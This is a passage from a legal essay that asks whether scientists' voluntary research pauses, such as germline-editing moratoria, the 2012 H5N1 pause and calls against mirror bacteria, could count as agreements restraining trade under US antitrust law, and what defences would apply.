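5. Under the heading "Common Commitment", they state that they focus solely on somatic treatments. They do not "support or condone" germline editing in clinical trials or for implantation until someone has adequately addressed the ethical and safety questions.

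A plaintiff would easily find language of agreement in the statement and in ARM's announcement of it. The statement's signature line begins "We the undersigned are committed". In the announcement, Sandy Macrae, the chief executive of Sangamo and co-chair of the task force that wrote the statement, said he was delighted to have worked with "sector peers" to "agree to these common principles and standards".

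The commitments are weaker than the heading suggests. The companies described what they were doing at the time and what they did not support, but none explicitly promised to stay out of germline editing for a given period, as Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics had come close to doing in 2015. The statement also seems to allow laboratory research on embryos, which ARM itself had opposed four years earlier. It has no end date and does not provide for inspections or penalties. James Burns, the chief executive of Casebia, told BioPharma Dive that the position could change as researchers gained experience, but that the standard they would have to meet was hard to define in advance.

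Under the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Code of Conduct*, the board can expel a member company by a two-thirds vote if there is clear evidence of a violation. The code does not mention germline editing, but it tells members to follow the rules of bodies such as the FDA and not to use countries with weak regulation to avoid safety standards. A member that offered embryo editing in such a country might therefore be expelled, though there is no sign that the alliance has ever threatened to expel anyone.

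The companies seem to have given up little, since none of them is known to have planned a germline product, but it is less clear what they stood to gain. Embryo editing and somatic treatments can target the same inherited disease, and a family that avoided the disease by editing an embryo would never need the treatment. A plaintiff could argue that makers of somatic treatments had agreed to discredit a future rival. The companies could answer that the FDA was not allowed to consider embryo editing, and that a scandal over edited babies would have hurt somatic treatments much more than competition from embryo editing would.

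### The ten-year call of 2025

On March 26, 2025, scientists, executives, bioethicists, religious leaders and patients met in Washington to discuss germline editing. ARM, ASGCT and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) then called for a ten-year global moratorium on its use. According to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*, ISCT's journal, *Cytotherapy*, published the text on May 21. The organizations announced it on May 27.

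The two scientific societies are professional bodies, but industry was well represented. Fierce Biotech named two company chief executives among the people behind the call: Miguel Forte of Kiji Therapeutics, who was also president of ISCT, and Devyn Smith of Arbor Biotechnologies. ARM's chief executive, Tim Hunt, had been an executive at Editas when he signed the 2019 letter to Azar. By then ARM had more than 400 members in 25 countries. ISCT (2025) said that it brought together scientific, clinical, regulatory and industry stakeholders.

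Earlier calls had asked people to hold back, but the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposed measures against those who did not. These were stronger national and international prohibitions, the denial of academic and financial incentives to researchers who do unsanctioned work, and restrictions on access to equipment and materials. Fierce Biotech reported that the proposals also included preventing patents on the technology and withdrawing funding from researchers who pursued it.

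These measures differ considerably under antitrust law. Only governments can change treaties and criminal laws, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* described the whole statement as non-binding guidance for legislatures. Equipment, however, is sold by companies, and an agreement among suppliers not to sell to an embryo-editing firm would be a group boycott in antitrust terms. There is no evidence that any supplier has made such an agreement.

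David Barrett, the chief executive of ASGCT, said that the field should not pursue a problematic technology when it already had effective tools such as gene therapy. This is a sensible medical argument, but a plaintiff's lawyer would notice that many of the companies in ARM develop those tools.

In November 2025, the three organizations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to news of "commercial efforts" to make germline editing normal. They called on regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursued germline editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks, and condemned "profit-driven attempts" to rewrite the human germline. By then, some companies fitted that description. Smith and Hunt renewed the call in August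 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

### The embryo-editing start-ups

At least four US start-ups have set out to edit human embryos. They are the most obvious potential plaintiffs, because a moratorium would keep their only planned product off the market.

The oldest is Bootstrap Bio, a California company. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that it was about 18 months old and raising money in June 2025. Its technology was meant to prevent inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. NPR (2025) reported that its chief executive, Chase Denecke, wanted to speed up the technology and expand people's idea of what biotechnology was for. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, aimed to prevent disease. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* lists a fertility doctor and two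 reproductive biologists from a primate research center among the company's scientific contributors.

Both companies have since closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to an April 2026 *WIRED* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics shut down abruptly soon after announcing its advisers in October 2025. A call to deny legitimacy to such firms may have deterred investors, but neither company is reported to have blamed the moratorium.

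Preventive, a San Francisco company founded in 2025 by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, is better funded. It has raised about $30 million, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*, and the *Wall Street Journal* identified OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong as early investors. Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo would cost about $5,000, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article reposted by cybertechmag (2025). At the time, none of the first three start-ups had significant staff or facilities. In May 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) described Preventive and a newer firm, Origin Genomics, as still pursuing the idea.

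Preventive raised millions after the call for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests that the call has not cut it off from investors. Its immediate obstacle is the law, which still bars the FDA from considering a trial. Preventive says it is doing preclinical research. A private boycott could hurt it more at that stage, because a company can study embryos without the FDA's approval but still needs equipment and materials.

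### The pause on bird flu research in 2012

Flu researchers reached a much more explicit agreement in 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. A US advisory board asked the teams and the journals to leave key details out of the published papers.

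On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they had "agreed on a voluntary pause of 60 days". They would not do research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets, but they would continue to study viruses that emerged in nature. The signers included the heads of the main laboratories doing this work, so a plaintiff would need little more evidence of an agreement.

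A commercial element is much harder to find in the bird flu pause. The signers worked at universities, hospitals and public institutes, and the experiments they stopped produced papers rather than products. The results could have helped vaccine makers in the long run, and Kawaoka had co-founded a flu vaccine company, FluGen, but the pause is not known to have delayed any vaccine.

The 60-day pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their safety rules. Laboratories funded by the US government had to wait until the following month, when the government issued its funding criteria. The government later paused its funding of certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses from October 2014 to December 2017. It made that decision as a funder, independently of any agreement among scientists.

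### The calls not to build mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be made of mirror images of natural molecules, as a left hand mirrors a right hand. Immune systems might fail to recognize them and natural predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread without much resistance.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented harm. They recommended that research aimed at creating them not be permitted, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. Adamala had previously worked toward a mirror cell herself. Her co-authors included Church, who had also signed the 2015 article on germline editing, and the genome entrepreneur Craig Venter.

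"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" put the first mirror bacterium at least a decade away, so no company was about to sell one. But mirror bacteria might one day cheaply produce mirror-image molecules, which are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The paper proposed no limits on research into the molecules themselves. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which earlier steps toward a mirror cell to restrict as well. Such restrictions could affect drug makers, because a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could be useful to them long before anyone could build a whole cell.

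### The pauses compared

| Pause or call | Signers | Commercial stake | Conduct stopped | Legal compulsion in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment and ARM position, 2015 | Five authors, including Sangamo's chief executive; then ARM, a trade body | High: Sangamo and other ARM members developed somatic treatments | All editing of human embryos, including research | FDA approval needed for clinical use; private laboratory research legal |
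| *Science* article, March 2015 | 18 authors, mostly academics | Several had founded or advised gene-editing companies | Clinical use only | FDA approval needed |
| Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics, December 2015 | Two competing companies | High, but neither planned germline products | Modifying germline cells; developing clinical uses | FDA approval needed; Congress blocked FDA review later that month |
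| Summit statement, December 2015 | 12 committee members | Some had company ties | Clinical use only | FDA approval needed; Congress blocked FDA review later that month |
| Lander and others, March 2019 | 18 scientists and bioethicists | Some had founded gene-editing companies | Clinical use, perhaps for five years, through pledges by governments | FDA review blocked |
| Letter to Azar, April 2019 | 62 people, 16 of them from biotechnology companies | High for the company signers | Clinical use, through a binding moratorium | FDA review blocked |
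| ARM statement of principles, August 2019 | 13 named companies | High: the signers developed somatic treatments | Clinical trials and implantation, with no end date | FDA review blocked |
| Ten-year call, 2025 | ARM, ASGCT and ISCT | High for ARM's members; start-ups stood to lose | Clinical use; also funding and supplies for those who pursue it | FDA review blocked; private laboratory research legal |
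| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Low: no known product delayed | Experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | None at first; US-funded work later had to wait for federal criteria |
| Mirror bacteria, since December 2024 | 38 scientists and policy experts | Low for now; possible use in making drugs | Research aimed at creating mirror bacteria | No specific ban when the call appeared |

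## Deciding whether there was an agreement, and whether it was protected

The flu researchers of 2012 announced that they had "agreed" to stop certain experiments. The 2015 *Science* article on germline editing discouraged clinical use but contained no promise to refrain from it. Section 1 reaches only agreements, so the flu researchers were more exposed on this point, although courts look at what people did as well as what they wrote. Even a proven agreement may escape liability under the protections for petitions to government, some political boycotts, and labor action.

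### The evidence courts require

The leading case on proving an agreement is *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). In 1968 Monsanto stopped supplying Spray-Rite, a discount wholesaler of weedkiller, after other distributors had complained about its low prices. Spray-Rite sued, alleging a price-fixing conspiracy, and a jury awarded it $3.5 million, which was trebled to $10.5 million. An appeals court thought it was enough that the termination had followed the complaints. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a manufacturer that receives complaints may still decide independently what to do. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" with an unlawful aim.

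Spray-Rite won anyway, because it had better evidence than the complaints. Monsanto had warned price-cutting distributors that they might not get enough of a new herbicide. When one of them held out, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, and the distributor then told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price. That reply mattered because, as a footnote in the opinion explains, in a case of this type the manufacturer must have sought the distributor's agreement and the distributor must have communicated it, not just followed the suggested price.

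Parallel behavior alone is even weaker evidence of an agreement. In the early 2000s, telephone customers sued the regional phone companies, which had all stayed out of one another's territories. The customers pointed to a remark by the chief executive of one company, Qwest, that competing there might bring in quick money but would not be right. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), Justice David Souter wrote for the Court that the complaint should be dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. A complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement before the defendants have to bear the expense of handing over their records. The opinion cites a treatise that separates suspicious conduct from "independent responses to common stimuli". If fifty laboratories read the same report of a hazard and each shelves the same experiment,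 they are responding to a common stimulus, and a shared sense that the work would be wrong does not turn their decisions into an agreement.

Plaintiffs without a document or confession therefore look for additional circumstances, which lawyers call plus factors. Judge Hector Gonzalez (2026), in *Dhamala v. Elsevier*, a case about academic publishers, lists the usual ones: a common motive to conspire, conduct against each party's own interest, and a high level of communication between the parties.

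An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), is more dangerous for anyone who circulates an invitation. A Texas cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded restrictions on the cheaper cinemas that showed films later. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct proof that they had discussed the demand with each other, but the Supreme Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and taking part in it was enough to establish an agreement.

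### The Berg letter and letters that bind nobody

The July 1974 letter on recombinant DNA raises the issue of agreement separately for its signers and its recipients.

Agreement is easiest to show among the eleven signers. They asked others "to join us in agreeing", so a court would hardly need to infer a common commitment. Courts usually treat the employees of one organization as a single party, so an agreement among only the four Stanford signers might not count, but the full group came from many separate institutions.

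For everyone else, the letter was only an invitation. A biologist who read it and dropped an experiment may have agreed with the signers, or may just have been frightened by what they wrote. If a court applied the *Monsanto* footnote by analogy, a plaintiff would have to show that the signers sought the biologist's agreement and that the biologist communicated it, so silence would not be enough. Roy Curtiss's written pledge would meet both requirements. Under *Interstate Circuit*, a plaintiff could try to include the majority who stayed silent, because the letter was public, every recipient knew that the others had received the same request, and the National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium universally observed.

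The plus factors are mixed. A laboratory that stopped alone risked losing its lead, as Berg's group did when it postponed its own experiment. That makes it somewhat more likely that scientists stopped because they expected their rivals to stop too. But fear of an untested hazard is a good reason for a laboratory to stop whatever the others do. A plaintiff may not need to resolve this, because the eleven signers are enough for an agreement. The number of other participants would matter more for how much the pause harmed competition.

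An open letter that binds nobody carries much less antitrust risk. The 2015 *Science* article and the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria recommended against certain work, but their authors made no promises to each other. Unless a plaintiff can show some understanding behind the text, such an article is an opinion about what other people should do, even if many readers take the advice. Authors who run competing companies should be more careful, because the FTC has warned about public invitations to coordinate.

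### When an association's advice becomes its members' agreement

Scientists often speak through a society or an academy, and a plaintiff will then argue that the organization's position is an agreement among its members. The success of that argument depends mainly on whether members have to follow the position.

The broadest recent ruling for plaintiffs concerns soccer. In 2018, the Spanish league La Liga wanted to play an official match in Miami. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, responded with a policy that official league matches must be played in the league's home territory. Relevent Sports, a promoter, sued. In *Relevent Sports v. U.S. Soccer Federation* (2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that a binding association rule designed to prevent competition is direct evidence of an agreement. The promoter did not have to show that anyone had conspired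 to pass the policy. The leagues had agreed to obey FIFA's rules when they joined, so even those that opposed the policy were parties to the agreement. The court did not decide whether the policy was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. That makes such a case fairly easy to start, as the title of Mahoney, Kaufman and Steen (2024) indicates: *Supreme Court's Cert Denial Leaves Low Pleading Bar for Claims*.

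Calling a rule ethical or advisory does not exempt it from antitrust law. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), lawyers defended a minimum fee schedule as purely advisory, but the evidence showed that they adhered to it, and the Supreme Court called it price fixing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court held that a ban on competitive bidding in a code of ethics was an unlawful agreement. In *Wilk v. AMA*, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the American Medical Association, which had been found to have run an illegal boycott of chiropractors. The association's ethical principles had told doctors not to associate professionally with practitioners it considered unscientific.

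The most useful precedent for a scientific society is *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), which the academy won. In 1980 the academy had labeled radial keratotomy, an operation for nearsightedness, "experimental" and called for more research. Eight eye surgeons sued under the antitrust laws and lost, both at trial and on appeal. Judge Easterbrook began the appeals court's opinion by saying that "there can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation or disciplined those who continued, and hospitals and insurers were free to decide for themselves how to respond to the label.

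Even under *Schachar*, doctors who urge caution may still have to defend themselves in court. Hall's opinion in *Vest v. Waring* concerns an earlier Sherman Act suit, filed in February 1982 over the same operation, in which the University of Miami and several doctors needed lawyers.

The 2015 genome-editing summit committee called clinical use "irresponsible" but had no power over attendees, so *Schachar* fits its statement. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine is closer to FIFA because it can expel members, but its code of conduct does not mention germline editing, and a separate statement of principles signed by 13 members does not bind the rest. But those 13 signed under the heading "Common Commitment", and a plaintiff would treat that document as the agreement itself.

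### The suit against academic publishers

A case now on appeal tests how readily courts will treat professional norms as agreements. On September 12, 2024, academic researchers sued six of the largest publishers of peer-reviewed journals, including Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature, and their trade association, the International Association of Scientific, Technical, and Medical Publishers (STM). The plaintiffs are now four scholars, led by Lucina Uddin, who want to represent a class of researchers.

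The suit is about a document of 21 ethical principles that STM issued in or around 2013. The plaintiffs drew three rules out of it:

- **Unpaid peer review.** The principles refer to the "volunteer work" of reviewers and remark that scholars who want to publish should do a fair share of reviewing. According to the plaintiffs, this fixes the price of their labor at zero.
- **Single submission.** The principles call it unethical to send the same manuscript to more than one journal at once. The plaintiffs argued that publishers would otherwise have to compete for papers and review them faster.
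- **Confidentiality.** Manuscripts under review "must not be shown to or discussed with others" without the editor's permission. The plaintiffs called this a gag rule that delays the spread of discoveries.

On January 30, 2026, Gonzalez dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had argued that the principles were themselves direct evidence of an agreement, and he took this to mean that he could consider only the text. He found that it gave guidance but set no binding rules. Nothing in it forbade a publisher to pay reviewers or to consider a paper that another journal was also considering. The confidentiality clause was worded more strictly, but he thought that a few uses of "must" and "shall" could not make a guide to best practice mandatory. He distinguished the FIFA policy because FIFA's members had to obey it. He conceded that looking beyond the document might yield circumstantial evidence of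 a conspiracy, but held that the plaintiffs had abandoned that argument. He also refused to let them amend the complaint. Since he found no agreement, he did not decide whether the practices were reasonable.

The scholars appealed to the Second Circuit, which had decided the FIFA case. *Academics Ask 2nd Circ. To Revive Publisher Conspiracy Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports their argument that the judge had credited the publishers' written rules and "discarded" how the publishers applied them. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) filed a brief supporting the scholars on June 18. The institute disclosed that some members of its boards, or their law firms, represent the scholars, but said they had no part in its decision to file.

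The brief's best point is that, according to the complaint, publishers joining STM must confirm that they follow the principles or equivalent ones, and the membership form states that all members "must adhere to these guidelines". The dismissal does not discuss this. If so, the principles look more like FIFA's policy than the judge accepted. The brief also describes a shared software tool that detects papers submitted to two journals at once, which is hard to explain if single submission is only advice. Finally, the brief argues that the scholars did not give up circumstantial evidence. On its reading, they said only that they would not rely on parallel conduct, and there are other ways to prove an agreement indirectly.

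The appeal was pending in June 2026, and no ruling has come to light since. If the dismissal stands, it will help scientific societies whose guidelines discourage an experiment in general terms, at least where the plaintiff relies on the text alone. It would help a society much less if the society makes applicants promise to comply or checks whether they do. Nonprofits also can't count on other judges to dismiss a case this early. According to Law360's *Mass. Judge Lets Early-Decision Antitrust Suit Proceed*, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused in August 2026 to dismiss claims that 32 universities used early-decision admissions, in which applicants commit to one school in advance, to raise tuition. She did dismiss the claims against the universities' consortium and two companies that process applications.

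### Petitions to government

If a plaintiff proves an agreement, the defendants' first line of protection is the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named for two Supreme Court cases. In the 1950s, a group of eastern railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business, and some of their material appeared to come from independent groups. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit people from joining together to persuade the government to act, even if they want the law in order to damage a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to efforts to influence executive officials.

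The protection for petitioning government applies whatever the petitioners' motives, so it covers companies that would profit from the ban they ask for. The April 2019 letter on germline editing to the US health secretary is a good example of a protected petition, since its signers asked only for government action. The plan that Eric Lander and his co-authors published a month earlier also depended on government action, but many of the governments were foreign. Courts have disagreed about whether the doctrine covers petitions to foreign governments. The US antitrust agencies say in their international guidelines that they treat such petitions the same way as petitions to the US government.

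Petitioners can lose this protection in two main ways. One is to petition as a sham, which the Court in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) described as using the government's process, rather than the result of that process, as a weapon against a competitor. Scientists who sincerely want a regulation are unlikely to fall under this exception, even if they lobby hard and lose.

The other is more relevant to research pauses, because it concerns private standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued. The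 steel companies replied that the code was practically legislation, so a campaign to influence it was a form of petitioning.

The Supreme Court rejected this in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). The association was a private group that included people with an economic interest in the outcome, and no government had given it official authority. The steel companies were therefore liable for the harm the code itself did in the marketplace, apart from any law that adopted it. The Court wrote, in a passage the Second Circuit quotes in the FIFA case, that agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase" certain products. A standard that rules out a type of experiment could similarly be described as an agreement not to perform it.

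*Allied Tube* leaves some room for private restraints that are incidental to a valid petition, but protection depends on the source of the harm. A researcher-led pause qualifies for petitioning protection if its organizers ask a government to impose the pause and leave enforcement to that government. They lose that protection, for at least part of their conduct, if they ask private bodies to act instead. The 2025 consortium was petitioning when it sought stronger national laws against germline editing, but not when it asked journal editors and private funders to "deny legitimacy" to people who pursue such work. That second request would need some other basis for protection. Under *Pennington*, a judge may also admit petitions as evidence of the purpose of other, unprotected conduct.

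### Boycotts for political ends

In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants after local officials failed to meet their demands for racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state trial court held the boycotters liable for about $1.25 million, relying in part on the state's antitrust statute. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. A state's power to regulate economic activity does not include the power to prohibit a peaceful political boycott of this sort.

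Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had reached a similar result under the Sherman Act. The National Organization for Women (NOW) had asked groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri sued because its hotels and restaurants were losing business. In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), the court held that the act did not cover a political boycott whose organizers did not compete with the businesses they hurt.

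This seems to help scientists, who usually stop work for reasons other than money, but the Court set a firm limit in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people in criminal cases. The city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. In September 1983, after years of unsuccessful lobbying, they stopped taking new cases until the fees went up. The criminal courts soon ran short of defense lawyers, and within about two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 for all hours.

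The lawyers argued, as scientists would, that they were petitioning the city and that they were engaged in political expression to get their clients a better defense. The Court was willing to assume that their motives were good, but still held the boycott illegal per se. The petitioning argument failed because the boycott was the means of obtaining legislation, and it restrained trade whether or not the city passed any. The political expression argument failed because the Mississippi boycotters in *Claiborne* had sought no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers' immediate aim was a higher price for their own services.

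A research pause comes closest to *Claiborne* if its participants lose by it, demand nothing for themselves and direct it at a public question. The 1974 signers meet this standard reasonably well, because they gave up experiments they wanted to do and the pause itself raised nobody's pay. A plaintiff would cite Stanford's patent application and Stanley Cohen's wish to keep his field from being singled out, but neither shows that the pause was meant to make money. The 13 companies of 2019 are in a weaker position, because makers of somatic treatments might benefit if embryo editing never became respectable. The oil importers who boycotted Puerto Rico over an environmental fee are in the same position as the trial lawyers.

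But even selfless scientists cannot be sure of this protection. The residents of Port Gibson were customers who took their business elsewhere, and NOW's supporters were not in the hotel business. Scientists who stop the same experiment are often rivals for grants, patents and priority, and they withhold their own work, as the trial lawyers did. *Claiborne* also concerned people who were demanding their constitutional rights. No court seems to have decided whether it protects competitors who stop work together because they think the work is dangerous.

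### Refusing work as employees

Strikes would be obvious restraints of trade without the exemption created by two statutes. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labor is not a commodity, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 restricts the power of federal courts to stop labor disputes by injunction. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the government prosecuted leaders of the carpenters' union over a strike and boycott against the brewer Anheuser-Busch, which had given certain work to members of another union. The Supreme Court read the statutes together and rejected the charges. It held that a union is safe from the Sherman Act as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside labor, and that judges may not consider whether the union's goals are wise.

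A work stoppage with a political motive can still fall under the labor laws. In 1980 the longshoremen's union refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. A Florida employer asked a court to order its workers to load a shipment of acid. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Court held that this was a labor dispute under the Norris-LaGuardia Act, so the judge could not order the union back to work while an arbitrator considered whether it had broken its contract. This was not an antitrust case, but *Hutcheson* ties the antitrust exemption to the same act. The decision therefore suggests that technicians who refuse an experiment out of concern for the world at large would not lose the exemption for that reason alone.

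A stoppage that is safe under antitrust law can still violate labor law. In another case over the same protest, *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Court held that the union had carried out an illegal secondary boycott, which is pressure on a business that has no dispute with the workers. The Court gave no weight to the union's political motive.

To qualify for the exemption, a research pause would need to resemble a dispute between employees and their employer. Laboratory staff who refuse to handle a dangerous organism until their university installs better containment are a fairly clear case, because they are objecting to their working conditions. The scientists of 1974 would have trouble qualifying because they had no dispute with their universities, many of them ran laboratories and supervised other people's work, and they acted through the National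 Academy of Sciences, which is not a labor organization. Scientists are most likely to lose the exemption if they bring in companies, funders or an academy as partners.

People who work for themselves also have a weaker claim. In *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942), the Supreme Court held that a dispute over the sale of fish by independent fishermen was not a labor dispute. But in 2022 a federal appeals court protected jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a demand for better pay, even though they were independent contractors. The court reasoned that they were selling their labor, not a product. A scientist with a consulting firm might try that argument, but it would be hard for a scientist who owns a biotechnology company to make it.

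Having nothing to gain helps scientists under *Claiborne* and *Trial Lawyers*, but *Hutcheson* protects workers who act in their own interest. A group that stops work purely for the public good therefore has a better claim to be a political boycott than a labor action. Pleading both would be risky without deciding what the stoppage was for.

### Scientists who petition and stop work together

The hardest pauses to classify combine an appeal to government with a halt in research. The 1974 letter asked the director of NIH to consider guidelines, and its signers stopped certain experiments in the meantime. In 2012, flu researchers wrote that governments and institutions needed time to work out what to do, and paused experiments for 60 days to give them that time.

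A court would probably divide such a pause according to where each restriction came from. The request to NIH is protected petitioning, and the consequences of NIH's decision are protected too, so a laboratory could not recover from the signers for experiments that the interim rules of February 28, 1975, kept it from doing. The protection probably does not cover the seven months before those rules, because the scientists would have deferred the experiments even if NIH had done nothing. The Supreme Court counted the same kind of fact against the trial lawyers.

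The scientists could answer that their halt was not meant to pressure anyone. The lawyers withheld services that the city badly needed and offered to return when it paid, whereas nobody in 1974 offered to resume the experiments if NIH gave in to a demand. This difference makes the halt much less objectionable, but it does not make it a petition. It may even weaken the *Claiborne* defense somewhat, because a halt meant to prevent an accident is less of a political message than a boycott meant to change a law. The flu pause has a better claim to that defense, since its announced purpose was to make room for public debate and most of its signers had no product to protect.

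Scientists who want more legal certainty can ask the government or a funding agency for a halt without agreeing among themselves to stop. They can publish their reasons and leave each laboratory to decide for itself what to do until the answer comes. The US government's decision in 2014 to stop funding certain virus experiments had much the same practical effect as a moratorium for the laboratories that depended on that funding, and it required no agreement among the scientists. This approach is slower, however. The 1974 signers stopped the experiments at once, while NIH took another seven months to issue its first rules.

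## Deciding whether the pause restrains trade or commerce

Even if no petitioning or labor protection covers an agreement, it can fall outside Section 1 because the Sherman Act reaches only restraints of trade or commerce. Academic scientists would probably think of this defense first. Courts have refused to exempt people for belonging to a profession or working for a charity, so the scientists would do better to argue that the pause stopped an experiment rather than a sale.

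### The end of the exemption for learned professions

When the Berg letter came out, scientists had some reason to think they were exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court had remarked in 1931 that doctors follow a profession and not a trade. In 1974 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that the practice of law was a learned profession and therefore not trade or commerce.

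The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* on June 16, 1975, less than four months after Asilomar. The Goldfarbs had contracted to buy a home in Fairfax County, Virginia, and needed a lawyer to examine the title. The first lawyer they asked quoted the fee in the county bar association's minimum fee schedule, 1 percent of the property's value. They wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less.

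The county bar argued that competition did not suit professionals because they aim to serve the community, not to increase their profits. Chief Justice Burger answered that the nature of an occupation, "standing alone, does not provide sanctuary from the Sherman Act". Examining a land title is a service, and exchanging a service for money is commerce in the ordinary sense. He also doubted that the bar's motives were wholly altruistic, because the state bar's 1962 fee report opened by warning that lawyers were committing "economic suicide".

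The act also requires an effect on interstate or foreign commerce. The Goldfarbs' title search was local work, but much of the money for home loans in the county came from outside Virginia, and the Court found that enough. A plaintiff who shows some effect need not prove how large it is. Most research would meet this requirement easily, because laboratories buy supplies and recruit staff across state lines.

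The Virginia State Bar also argued that it was exempt as a state agency. The Court held that the state must compel the anticompetitive conduct, not merely prompt it. Scientists at a state university such as UCSF therefore could not rely on their employer's public status if they joined a private pause.

The Court softened the ruling a little in footnote 17, writing that it would be unrealistic to treat professions as interchangeable with other businesses and that their public service aspect might require courts to treat some practices differently. A U.S. Department of Justice speech called this a "glimmer of hope" for professional restraints other than price fixing. But the footnote is about whether a restraint is lawful once the act applies, and it does not put professional work outside commerce. Scientists would therefore find it more useful for justifying a pause than for arguing that the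 pause falls outside commerce.

### Accreditation, admissions and donations

Senator Sherman did not think his act applied to schools or temperance societies. He saw no more reason to exempt temperance societies by name than "churches or school-houses", according to a dissent in the Brown University case that MIT News excerpted. Kolovos (1996), in *Antitrust Law and Nonprofit Organizations*, calls Sherman's view of such bodies outdated, because modern nonprofits make contracts and engage in other businesslike activities. Courts now look at the activity in question, and they have found several activities to be noncommercial.

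The leading example is accreditation. In 1966 the Middle States Association, a nonprofit accreditor, refused to consider an application from Marjorie Webster Junior College because the college was run for profit. The college won at trial, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed in *Marjorie Webster Junior College, Inc. v. Middle States Association* (1970). Chief Judge Bazelon reasoned that Congress had designed the Sherman Act for business. An incidental restraint in the noncommercial parts of the liberal arts and learned professions was not enough for the act to apply, unless the defendant had "an intent or purpose to affect the commercial aspects of the profession".

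Bazelon also gave an example of accreditation that would fall within the act. If an association rejected every college that bought textbooks from a supplier who refused discounts to the association's members, it would be hard to imagine any motive except a commercial one. A fairly similar case arose in June 1995, when, Kolovos recounts, the Justice Department sued the American Bar Association for allegedly using law school accreditation to fix the salaries of professors and other staff. The association settled at once without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to ignore salaries when it accredited schools and to drop any requirement that they be nonprofit, the kind of requirement Marjorie Webster had failed to overturn.

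Courts have treated admissions decisions similarly. Burton Selman was studying medicine in Mexico when numerous US medical schools rejected his applications to transfer. He sued several of them and the Association of American Medical Colleges. In *Selman v. Harvard Medical School* (1980), a federal district court in New York found that admissions criteria were noncommercial and outside the act, and the Second Circuit affirmed that October. In *William L. Donnelly v. Boston College* (1977), the First Circuit also doubted that law schools had "commercial objectives" in admissions, though it decided the case on the ground that the plaintiff had no evidence of an agreement.

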